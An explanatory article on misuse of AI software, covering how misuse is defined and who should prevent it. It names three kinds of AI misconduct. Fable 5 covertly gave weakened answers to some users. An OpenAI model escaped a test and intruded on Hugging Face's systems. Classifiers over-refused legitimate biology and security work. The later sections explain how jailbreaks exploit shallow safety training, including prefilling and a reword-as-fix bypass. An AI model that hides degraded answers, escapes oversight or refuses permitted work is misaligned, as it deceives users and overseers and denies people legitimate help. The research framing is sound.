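# Misuse and unintended use of AI software: jailbreaking, out-of-scope use and over-reliance

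## What counts as misuse of AI software

Misuse of AI software is use that causes or risks harm through the conduct of whoever operates it. Some people intend harm, such as those who get a chatbot to write malicious code or draft messages for a fraud. Others cause or risk harm unintentionally, by accepting a wrong answer or by running a program on a task or a group of people for which nobody designed or tested it. Researchers, companies and lawmakers all use the word "misuse", but often for only part of this range. Such inconsistency is common in writing on AI risk. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published lists and noted that the same word may describe different problems, while different words may describe the same one.

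### From the request to the answer

Any use of AI software involves three roles. The developer builds the model. The deployer offers it to others in a product or installs it in a workplace. A software firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model is a deployer, and so is a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool. The user operates the software, for example by typing requests to a chatbot and reading its answers. One organisation can fill more than one role. Anthropic, for instance, develops the Claude models and runs its own chat service on them.

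The EU's AI Act defines "provider" and "deployer" a little differently from ordinary usage. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops a system or model, or commissions one, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that uses an AI system is a deployer in both senses. A firm that sells a chatbot running on someone else's model is a deployer in ordinary usage but a provider under the Act. Someone at home asking a chatbot about a rash is neither under the Act.

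Developers use several safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's own. A usage policy states which uses the developer permits and which it forbids. It blocks nothing by itself, but the staff who build the other safeguards work from it. Safety training makes the model inclined to decline harmful requests, but it leaves gaps. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that exploits these gaps to make it produce what its safeguards should block. Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and answers during the conversation. Anthropic's are versions of Claude, each set up to detect particular violations. When one flags a violation, the company can add instructions to the prompt to steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from answering. Monitoring covers many conversations and accounts, because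 some violations show only in aggregate: each post in an automated influence operation may look harmless on its own. If staff find a pattern of violations, they can warn the account holder or close the account.

Deployers can add their own layers of safeguards. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, a help page for firms that build on Claude, suggests limiting customers to a fixed set of prompts, switching on extra filters, and suspending people who repeatedly break the rules. In its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, the law firm Hogan Lovells calls such layering by its usual name, "defence-in-depth": if one safeguard fails, others may still prevent the harm.

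Nearly all of these safeguards work by detecting forbidden requests or answers. A doctor who believes the software's wrong diagnosis has not sent a forbidden request, so a classifier has nothing to flag and the account shows no unusual pattern. Whether these safeguards can help therefore depends on the kind of misuse.

### Intent and scope

The word "misuse" conflates whether the user intended harm with whether the use was within the software's intended purpose. The intended purpose is the use that the developer states in its instructions, policies and documentation. These are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible.

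| | Within the intended purpose | Outside the intended purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **User intends harm** | A fraudster has a chatbot write fluent business letters and sends them to victims. No jailbreak is necessary. | A criminal jailbreaks a model to write malware. |
| **User intends no harm** | A doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an approved tool. A lawyer has a chatbot draft a brief and files it with court decisions that the chatbot invented. | A hospital runs a tool on a kind of patient on whom nobody tested it. |

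The five cases need different remedies. The malware author has to get past the safeguards, so better safeguards make the work harder. The fraudster's request may match an honest customer's word for word, so a model couldn't decline one without declining the other. The hospital needs to know which patients the developer tested the tool on. The software did the kind of work the doctor and the lawyer got it for, but did it badly. They needed someone able to see the mistake to check the output.

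Some of these placements are debatable. The fraudster belongs in the left-hand column only if we describe the use by its task, which is writing a letter. Its aim is to cheat the recipient, and no ordinary usage policy allows that. In the lawyer's case, the developer may offer the chatbot for research and drafting but also tell users to verify its output. If verification is a condition of use, filing the brief unchecked was outside the tool's purpose, and the case moves one cell to the right. The doctor's case would move in the same way if the tool's instructions required an independent reading first.

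Some cases also fit neither row well. Suppose a person in distress asks a chatbot for information about self-harm, is refused, and asks again while pretending to write a short story. The method is a jailbreak and the request is outside the intended purpose, but the harm would fall on the person asking. Classing this as malicious use groups someone who needs help with malware authors, while classing it as use without harmful intent overlooks the danger. A novelist with a real manuscript might type the same sentences, and the model would have no other information to tell the two apart. Anthropic works with ThroughLine, an organisation that provides online crisis support, on where and how its models should respond to conversations about self-harm, so that they neither refuse to engage altogether nor misread what the user wants. This approach seems right, and simply sorting users into hostile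 and harmless would not lead to it.

Getting round a safeguard is poor evidence of malice. Anthropic, for example, runs a bug bounty programme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, and participants jailbreak its models with the company's permission.

### Which question the main definitions answer

The oldest of the definitions still in use has no place for malice at all. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, writing from the Catholic University of America and the Honeywell Technology Center about automation of every kind, sorted people's dealings with it under four terms:

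- *Use* is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by its human operators.
- *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads operators to stop monitoring the machine properly or biases their decisions.
- *Disuse* is neglect or under-use of automation.
- *Abuse* is the automation of a function by designers, and its introduction by managers, without due regard for what it does to human performance.

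In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefit of them. Lee and See describe misuse in this sense as inadvertent.

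Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse mostly to false alarms, which are hard to avoid when faults are rare. An alarm might catch 99% of real faults and go off wrongly in only 1% of the other checks. If one check in 10,000 has a fault, a million checks will produce 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. The operator hears about a hundred false alarms for every true one and soon stops listening. The alarm is accurate by most standards, but its designers failed to consider how rare the fault was when they chose the threshold. Parasuraman and Riley also argue that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, because it leaves operators with whatever duties the machine happens not to cover. The people who designed the job may therefore be partly to blame for an inattentive operator.

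This vocabulary became standard in research on automation. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, uses "misuse" for over-reliance and "disuse" for under-use without further comment. AI companies now use "misuse" differently. Anthropic's safeguards staff use it for the actions of hostile customers, which they try to prevent partly by looking for "indicators of abuse", such as sudden spikes in an account's activity. By Parasuraman and Riley's definition, the doctor who accepts the wrong diagnosis is misusing the software, but the malware author is not, because he doesn't trust it more than he should.

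The EU's AI Act defines misuse by scope. Under Article 3, a system's intended purpose is the use for which the provider intends it, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as set out in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is any use outside that purpose which may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition does not depend on the user's state of mind, so misuse can be deliberate or accidental. Because other systems include other AI systems, misuse also need not involve a human mistake at the moment it happens. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes the foreseeable behaviour as "readily predictable human behaviour". Providers of high-risk systems, such as those in certain sensitive fields listed in the Act, must assess the risks of both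 intended use and foreseeable misuse, and warn deployers of them in the instructions.

Both definitions are in force. The Act's general provisions have applied since February 2025, while the rules for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. A marked-up copy of *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments did not change either definition.

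Defining misuse as use outside a product's scope is difficult for general-purpose software. The manufacturer of a program that reads chest X-rays can state its purpose in a sentence, but nobody can do that for a chatbot that writes poems, contracts and code. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, observed that the concept is typical of product-safety law and "sits oddly" with such systems, and that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their policies to reduce their exposure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, would make this much harder. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended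 purpose. On this reading, a company that advertises its chatbot more widely can classify fewer uses as misuse. Forbidding a use in the terms of service would not suffice if the provider's examples and marketing promoted it.

The EU AI Act defines foreseeable misuse by reference to a system's intended purpose, which it defines as the use the provider intends. The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), from the law firm White & Case, objects that the Act doesn't explain whether the provider, the deployer or a third party determines this purpose. As worded, the objection goes too far, but there is some uncertainty when the provider changes. A deployer who alters a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on a provider's obligations, and it is then unclear which statement of purpose should be used to judge the next user.

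The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks, classifies risks partly by intent. An earlier version, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), took 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications and coded each by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. A risk counts as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. This definition is broader than malice, since it would seem to include a manager who expects some harm as a side effect and goes ahead. The coders followed each source's description of the risk and did not infer intent. They coded 34% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and put the other 31% in a residual category because the intent was unclear or could go either way.

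Intended human action after deployment was the most common combination, at 18% of all risks, while unintended human action after deployment made up 5%. The gap probably overstates how much more experts worry about malicious users than careless ones, because some careless use is probably counted in another category. Unintended acts of an AI system after deployment make up another 15% of the risks, and when a user believes a false answer, an author can just as well name the answer as the cause. These percentages are shares of entries in published lists, so they don't measure how often people are harmed.

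The Repository's second classification, by type of harm, separates the two groups of users. "Malicious actors & misuse" is one domain, and "overreliance and unsafe use" falls under another, on human-computer interaction. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, shortens the first heading to "Malicious Actors" and describes its contents as intentional misuse by bad actors.

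Counts of real incidents depend on these choices. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page applies the Repository's categories to 988 reported incidents, of which 560 are classed as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 193 of the 988. The five largest domains account for 948, which leaves at most 40 for human-computer interaction, the domain that includes over-reliance. Software assigned the categories, and the results look rough. It listed a human as the main cause in only 281 incidents, so at least 135 of the intentional ones are not attributed mainly to a human, which is hard to believe of so many.

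The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Malfunctions include false information and misleading medical advice that users take at face value, according to a summary by the security association ASIS International. This classification, too, treats the lawyer and the doctor as victims of a faulty product and leaves out their own failure to check.

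Applied to the five cases, the three definitions agree on very little:

| Case | Parasuraman and Riley | EU AI Act | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal who jailbreaks a model | No term fits | Misuse, if foreseeable | Intentional; malicious actors |
| Fraudster without a jailbreak | No term fits | Misuse, if the stated purpose excludes fraud and the use is foreseeable | Intentional; malicious actors |
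| Lawyer with invented citations | Misuse | Depends on the instructions | Unintentional; over-reliance or false information |
| Hospital with untested patients | Misuse by staff, perhaps abuse by managers | Misuse, if foreseeable | Unintentional; unsafe use or lack of robustness |
| Doctor with an approved tool | Misuse | Normally no misuse | Unintentional; over-reliance |

From here on, "misuse" has the broad sense of any use of AI software that causes or risks harm through the user's conduct, whether or not the user meant harm. Malicious use is use by someone who intends harm or crime, and irresponsible use is careless use by someone who intends neither. Out-of-scope use is use for a purpose, population or setting for which nobody designed or tested the software. Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong. It does not imply fault, since even a careful doctor can over-rely if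 they have no means of spotting the error.

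## Four views of who should prevent the harm

Several parties could have prevented each of these harms. When a lawyer files a brief with invented court decisions, the lawyer could have looked them up, the developer could have built a chatbot that invents fewer, the law firm could have required a second reader, and the court could have checked the citations on filing. Hardly anyone thinks only one of them should act. The disagreement is about who should do most of the work and who should pay when nobody does it. People who write about AI misuse give four main answers, and several of those named below hold parts of more than one.

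### The user answers for the use

A general-purpose tool has many uses, and only the person operating it knows which one they intend. In 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, used this reasoning to oppose a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that it makes more sense to regulate those products than the motor. He objected in particular that the bill could make developers liable for what other people did with their models.

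Much existing practice works this way. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for its contents, whoever or whatever drafted it, and a doctor answers for the treatment they order. In their terms of use, developers forbid crime and tell customers to check what the software produces. OpenAI has argued in court that a teenager's "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death.

This view implies prosecuting the fraudster, disciplining the lawyer and leaving the tool alone. It suits advocates of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer of such a model can't monitor how people use it or recall it, so a law that made developers liable for every use would in practice end open release.

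The argument works best for professionals, who are trained and paid to check outputs. It works less well for someone at home asking about a rash, or for a doctor with no independent way to spot an error. It relies on deterrence to stop malicious users, but deterrence does little against people who expect to get away with it, and punishment comes too late if the harm is irreversible.

### The developer builds for foreseeable misuse

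One view is that developers should prevent the harm, because terms of use restrain only people who intend to follow them. Anthropic gave roughly this reason in June 2026 for building one of its restrictions into the software, saying that this "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A developer can also change the product for everyone at once, which no hospital or court can do, and it profits from wide use. The EU AI Act's rules on foreseeable misuse rest on similar reasoning, and Parasuraman and Riley likewise traced operators' inattention partly to the design of their jobs.

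Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how far a developer can go to prevent harm. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work, and gave the public Fable 5 with much heavier safeguards.

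*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how Anthropic sets the level of suspicion at which a safety classifier blocks a request. Anthropic deliberately set this threshold so low that the classifier also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin reduces the number of harmful requests that get through by mistake. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the threshold will usually unlock only something in the margin. The drawback is that the classifier refuses more requests from honest users.

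Whether that price is worth paying depends on four quantities. Anthropic doesn't put its reasoning in symbols, but a simple inequality captures it. Blocking a type of request is worthwhile if

p × g × H > (1 − p) × c

where p is the share of such requests that come from someone dangerous, g is the chance that a refusal actually prevents the harm, H is the size of the harm, and c is the cost of refusing an honest user. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous and a refusal always works. Blocking then pays if the harm is more than about a million times as bad as one needless refusal. If the attacker can get the same help elsewhere 99 times out of 100, the harm has to be about a hundred million times as bad.

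Anthropic judged H to be enormous for biology and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the reasons. The model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and Anthropic's assessments indicated that it could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". Harmful and harmless work also look alike, so someone planning an attack can present the work as ordinary research. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. The alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while Anthropic built a more precise classifier.

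This view leads to regulation of developers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected to the order that had forced it to withdraw the model, but supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. Later that month Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. The company has an interest in such a rule, since a firm that has already paid for expensive safeguards gains if its rivals must pay too. But there is also a real argument for the rule, because without it a careful developer may lose frustrated customers to a careless one.

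### Safety depends on the setting

*AI safety is not a model property* is the fullest statement of the opposing case. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published it in March 2024 in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. An attacker can get help from a model while withholding the facts that would reveal the attack. The model then lacks the information it needs to refuse correctly, and better training can't supply it.

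Their first example is a phishing email, which may tell someone that a project deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. The text is ordinary and the malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. Their second example is biological weapons. They say the information is already online, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the agent. Most of the questions involved are about biology in general, so a model could reliably avoid helping only by refusing all bioengineering. Their third example is disinformation. They cite research which found that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false content did. A propagandist could therefore ask an entirely truthful model for accurate news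 summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

The argument extends to users who intend no harm to others, such as students who cheat, because a model can't detect whether an essay question is homework. Narayanan and Kapoor expressly exclude over-reliance on legal or medical advice from the argument. They think studying the models makes sense there, since the error is in the output itself.

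Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They originally included intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who has consented. The only sure way to refuse those images is to refuse all nudes, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile tradeoff, but they say that refusing all emails would be hard to justify.

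They make four recommendations:

- Put most defences where attackers use the output. Against phishing, this means email scanners and lists of dangerous links, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.
- Judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing models and other technology. With colleagues, they had found this low for open models that detect software vulnerabilities and substantial for intimate images made without consent.
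- Use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to misuse a system, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Whether someone can misuse the model is not worth testing, because the answer is always yes.
- Have outsiders lead that work. A developer that builds the best possible attack with its own model may learn of a danger it can't fix, and would prefer not to know.

Narayanan and Kapoor still say that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the burden of harmful use, since they profit from beneficial use, though the law has no tool to enforce this. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Monitoring is easier than real-time refusal because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes at the resulting attack. They also admit that defences outside the model place a burden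 on everyone else. For example, now that anyone can fake a realistic video, we all have to learn not to trust videos on sight.

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), by the security engineer Rescorla, argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical because they can turn to open models, so policy should address the effects of misuse. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a company in Prague reproduced the few Anthropic cybersecurity results that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller model with a more sophisticated harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to tools and directs its work. If much of the capability comes from the harness, restricting a few leading models prevents less misuse.

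In the best reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) accepts most of this argument but rejects the generalisation. Cullen argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that training models to refuse is not useless, so the disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest and concerns how many exceptions the generalisation has.

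Biology is the most important candidate. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's wider work, calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk. In 2024 the pair could say that a chatbot mostly repeated what was already online. Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5, a 2026 model, contradicts that, and the company says the model can give operational support, which is relevant to the practical steps the pair considered hard. But the launch of Fable 5 also supported their reasoning. Anthropic blocked almost all of biology to be confident of stopping the few dangerous users, much as they had said a developer would have to. They had presented this result as absurd, but Anthropic accepted it for the same kind of reason that led Narayanan and Kapoor to accept a ban on nudes. In the inequality, they had assumed that g was small, and Anthropic now puts both g and H much higher.

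Anthropic's practice also combines the two positions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards and different customers, which is hard to describe if safety is a property of the model alone. Vetting an organisation before giving it access provides Anthropic with some of the context that a prompt alone lacks.

Defending the target also has limits. Rescorla warns that much malicious AI-generated content can't be reliably detected once it is circulating, and that attackers currently have the advantage in cybersecurity and may keep it for some time. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's side of the debate, which acknowledges in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that its argument about misuse depends on the balance between offence and defence.

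### Restriction and distrust have costs

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To find out what the agent had done, staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material, which included real attack commands, to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have such a model ready, but adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

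In *The safety penalty*, David Bianco (2026) of Cisco's security research group Talos goes further. He uses the title phrase for the time defenders lose when safeguards block legitimate work. He argues that attackers avoid this delay because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. He advises security teams to record how often their models refuse, and either keep a fallback or use a model that never refuses. His main example, an intrusion at Hugging Face, is less one-sided than he makes it. Another developer's caution did delay the defenders, but he also reports that the intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test for which OpenAI had removed its safeguards. The attack therefore came from OpenAI's failure to contain its model.

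Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security, made the most detailed complaint about Fable 5. Researchers had found that the model refused to review code for security problems but would work on the same code if asked to fix it. The US government treated this as a jailbreak. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, so no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at defence. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that more than a hundred security specialists, led by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asked the government to lift its export controls. When the model came back, it had a new classifier that stopped the technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless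 requests during routine coding and debugging, which Moussouris's second post, *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, calls "the daily work of defense".

Moussouris draws on two precedents. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among governments, added "intrusion software" to its lists in language so broad that it also covered sharing information about flaws and attacks. She and other experts spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so browsers and web services shipped with weak encryption that attackers could break. The Wassenaar precedent fits well, because it also involved a rule that couldn't separate defence from attack. The encryption rule is a looser parallel, because it weakened a protection that everyone used, whereas a refusal withholds a tool that can also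 be used to attack. Moussouris would keep some safeguards but remove those most likely to obstruct defenders, and she would give defenders broad access to the strongest models as fast as possible.

Biologists had similar trouble. Silicon Canals reported that at launch, Fable 5 blocked questions about the basic biology of cancer, as well as about prions and vaccines that use mRNA. The classifier had even reacted to sessions in which the only input was "Hello", according to a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling. Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August, and in the company's own tests, biology questions then sent users to a weaker model about 85% less often. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so by Anthropic's own account the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

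Safeguards also have drawbacks that are harder to measure. Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, and after an outcry it apologised and made the restriction visible. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for AI research while hindering others. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls, limited releases and heavy safeguards may concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and draw money away from repairing vulnerable systems. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards also kept several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, because it refused or rerouted some of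 their test prompts.

Distrust can do harm even when no safeguard is involved. After many warnings about AI errors, a doctor may reject a correct diagnosis, which Parasuraman and Riley would have called disuse. The cardiologist Eric Topol and the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar raised this problem in the New York Times article *The Robot Doctor Will See You Now* (2025). They pointed to trials in which AI alone did better than doctors using it, and suggested that hospitals might sometimes divide the work between doctors and AI instead of having a doctor review every answer. Requiring someone to always check the software reduces errors only if the checking removes more errors than it adds.

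Public complaints give one-sided evidence on whether refusals do more harm than good, because a defender whose request is refused can write a blog post about it, while an attacker who gives up after a refusal tells nobody. Many of the critics also work for security firms, which need unrestricted tools and know from experience the harm of going without them. Their reports show that c in the inequality is well above zero, but not that it outweighs the harm prevented.

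### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much inconvenience to honest people is acceptable to prevent a rare catastrophe. Much of it depends on questions that evidence can answer:

- Can safeguards stop a determined user, or do they only make misuse slower and more expensive?
- How much can an attacker do with a jailbroken model that they couldn't do with an open-weight model or other available tools?
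- How much of the harm that malicious users actually cause begins with requests that look the same as honest ones?
- When attackers and defenders both have a new capability, which side gains more from it?
- How often do safeguards block legitimate work, and what does the delay cost?
- How well does software perform when people use it on tasks or groups for which nobody tested it?
- Can users who have a duty to check an output tell when it is wrong?
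- Do people do more harm by accepting wrong advice from AI or by rejecting right advice?

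## How jailbreaks get past safety training

A language model learns to refuse after it has acquired most of its abilities. The developer first trains it on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model languages and facts, including some knowledge that would help a criminal. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, describe the usual method, in which the model imitates example answers and the developer then adjusts it towards answers that raters prefer. Safety training changes which answer is most probable but leaves much of the harmful knowledge in place, so a jailbreak can make the harmful answer probable again.

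OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request fully or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this approach in the company's o3 model. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording was slightly blunter. It had learned to judge the apparent intent of the request, which a user can disguise, rather than the danger of the answer.

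When training GPT-5, OpenAI scored each answer's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1 and multiplied the two scores to get the reward. A plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little, so training favours answers that are as helpful as the policy allows. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, this method made answers safer when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses, but made little difference to safety when the request was openly malicious. Jailbreaks can still work, because the model must recognise a dangerous answer in whatever form the user asks for it.

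### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The standard explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. They tested about 30 prompting methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, and traced the failures to two causes.

*Competing objectives* arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. A prompt can exploit this by creating a situation where the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing unlikely text. In one control experiment, Wei and colleagues reversed the instructions that discouraged refusal, and the share of harmful requests that GPT-4 answered fell from 25% to zero. This suggests that the conflict made the jailbreak work.

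*Mismatched generalisation* happens because pretraining covers a much wider range of inputs than safety training. A model may understand a request in a form that its safety training never included, and answer it as it would any other. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in one encoded format, but the more capable GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third of the harmful ones.

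Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would solve neither problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from what the training rewards, and every new ability is one more thing for safety training to cover. They argued that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't block an encoded request that it can't decode. Training against known tricks had limited value. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack they tried, but some other method worked for each of 32 harmful requests. On 317 further requests, at least one method worked for 96% on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

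Those rates describe models from 2023, and the evidence for the causes was indirect because outsiders could not inspect how companies had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis. Researchers continue to use the hypothesis. For example, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) investigates whether techniques that a model resists separately can succeed together because safety training did not cover the combination.

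### Why the first words matter

Qi and colleagues found that safety training may mostly affect how an answer begins. When given 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained model Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers with one of two stock refusal phrases. The version from before safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers began its answers with a refusal, that share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Even a model with no safety training usually finishes a refusal once it has begun, because text that opens with a refusal normally continues as one.

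This gives training a shortcut. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful remainder, given that opening)

Safety training can bring the chance of a complete harmful answer close to zero just by making the model unlikely to start one. If the model still almost always continues a harmful answer once it has begun, anything that gets it to start will usually produce the full answer. Qi and colleagues compared the token-by-token predictions of models with and without safety training and found that they differed much more over the first few tokens than later. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

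Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why safety training mostly affects the start of a refusal. A model learns little from a token it already expected. The usual training rule adjusts the model's score for the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose an untrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1% and a later word 95%. Then 1 − p is 0.99 for the first word and 0.05 for the later one, so most of the learning happens at the start. Their proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of each later token. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, which supports only a weaker version of the claim.

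The finding fits both causes that Wei and colleagues proposed. Pretraining rewards continuing an answer once it has begun, which competes with refusing. Ordinary safety training data also contains almost no answers that begin harmfully and then stop, because people don't naturally write them.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote 256 such examples and trained Llama-2 on them. This cut the success rate of attacks that supplied the opening from 42–57% to 3–5%, and the model remained almost as useful. Automated search was harder to stop. Its success rate fell from 37% to 18% on one set of requests and from 66% to 19% on another.

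Later defences extend the idea:

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and reports that this suppresses unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard training, including well past the opening.
- *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signals of harm grow clearer as a harmful answer continues, so a developer can use them to stop the answer midway.
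- *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before it replies, so that safety no longer depends on the first words of the reply.

Lyu and colleagues argue that greater depth alone is not enough, because models tend to continue at every point in an answer. They want models trained to stop wherever a harmful passage begins.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the leading models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow safety training comes from selected models and settings, and does not show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end. The token-by-token comparison also requires a copy of the model from before safety training, which outsiders rarely have for a closed commercial model.

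### The main classes of jailbreak

Most published techniques belong to one of four broad classes, each of which exploits one or both of the causes.

| Class | How it works | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| False context or role | The user presents a harmful request as fiction, research or a part for the model to play. | Competing objectives |
| Gradual escalation | The user begins with harmless questions and approaches the forbidden one over several turns. | Probably both |
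| Unusual languages or formats | The user puts the request in a form that the model understands but safety training rarely covered. | Mismatched generalisation |
| Automated search | A program generates and tests many variants of a prompt until one works. | Whichever gap it finds |

Of these techniques, escalation has the least certain classification. Each step continues naturally from the last, so the model's tendency to give a helpful, consistent reply competes with its tendency to refuse. Training on single requests may also prepare a model poorly for harm that builds up over a conversation. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, note that filters that check one message at a time can miss such harm for a similar reason.

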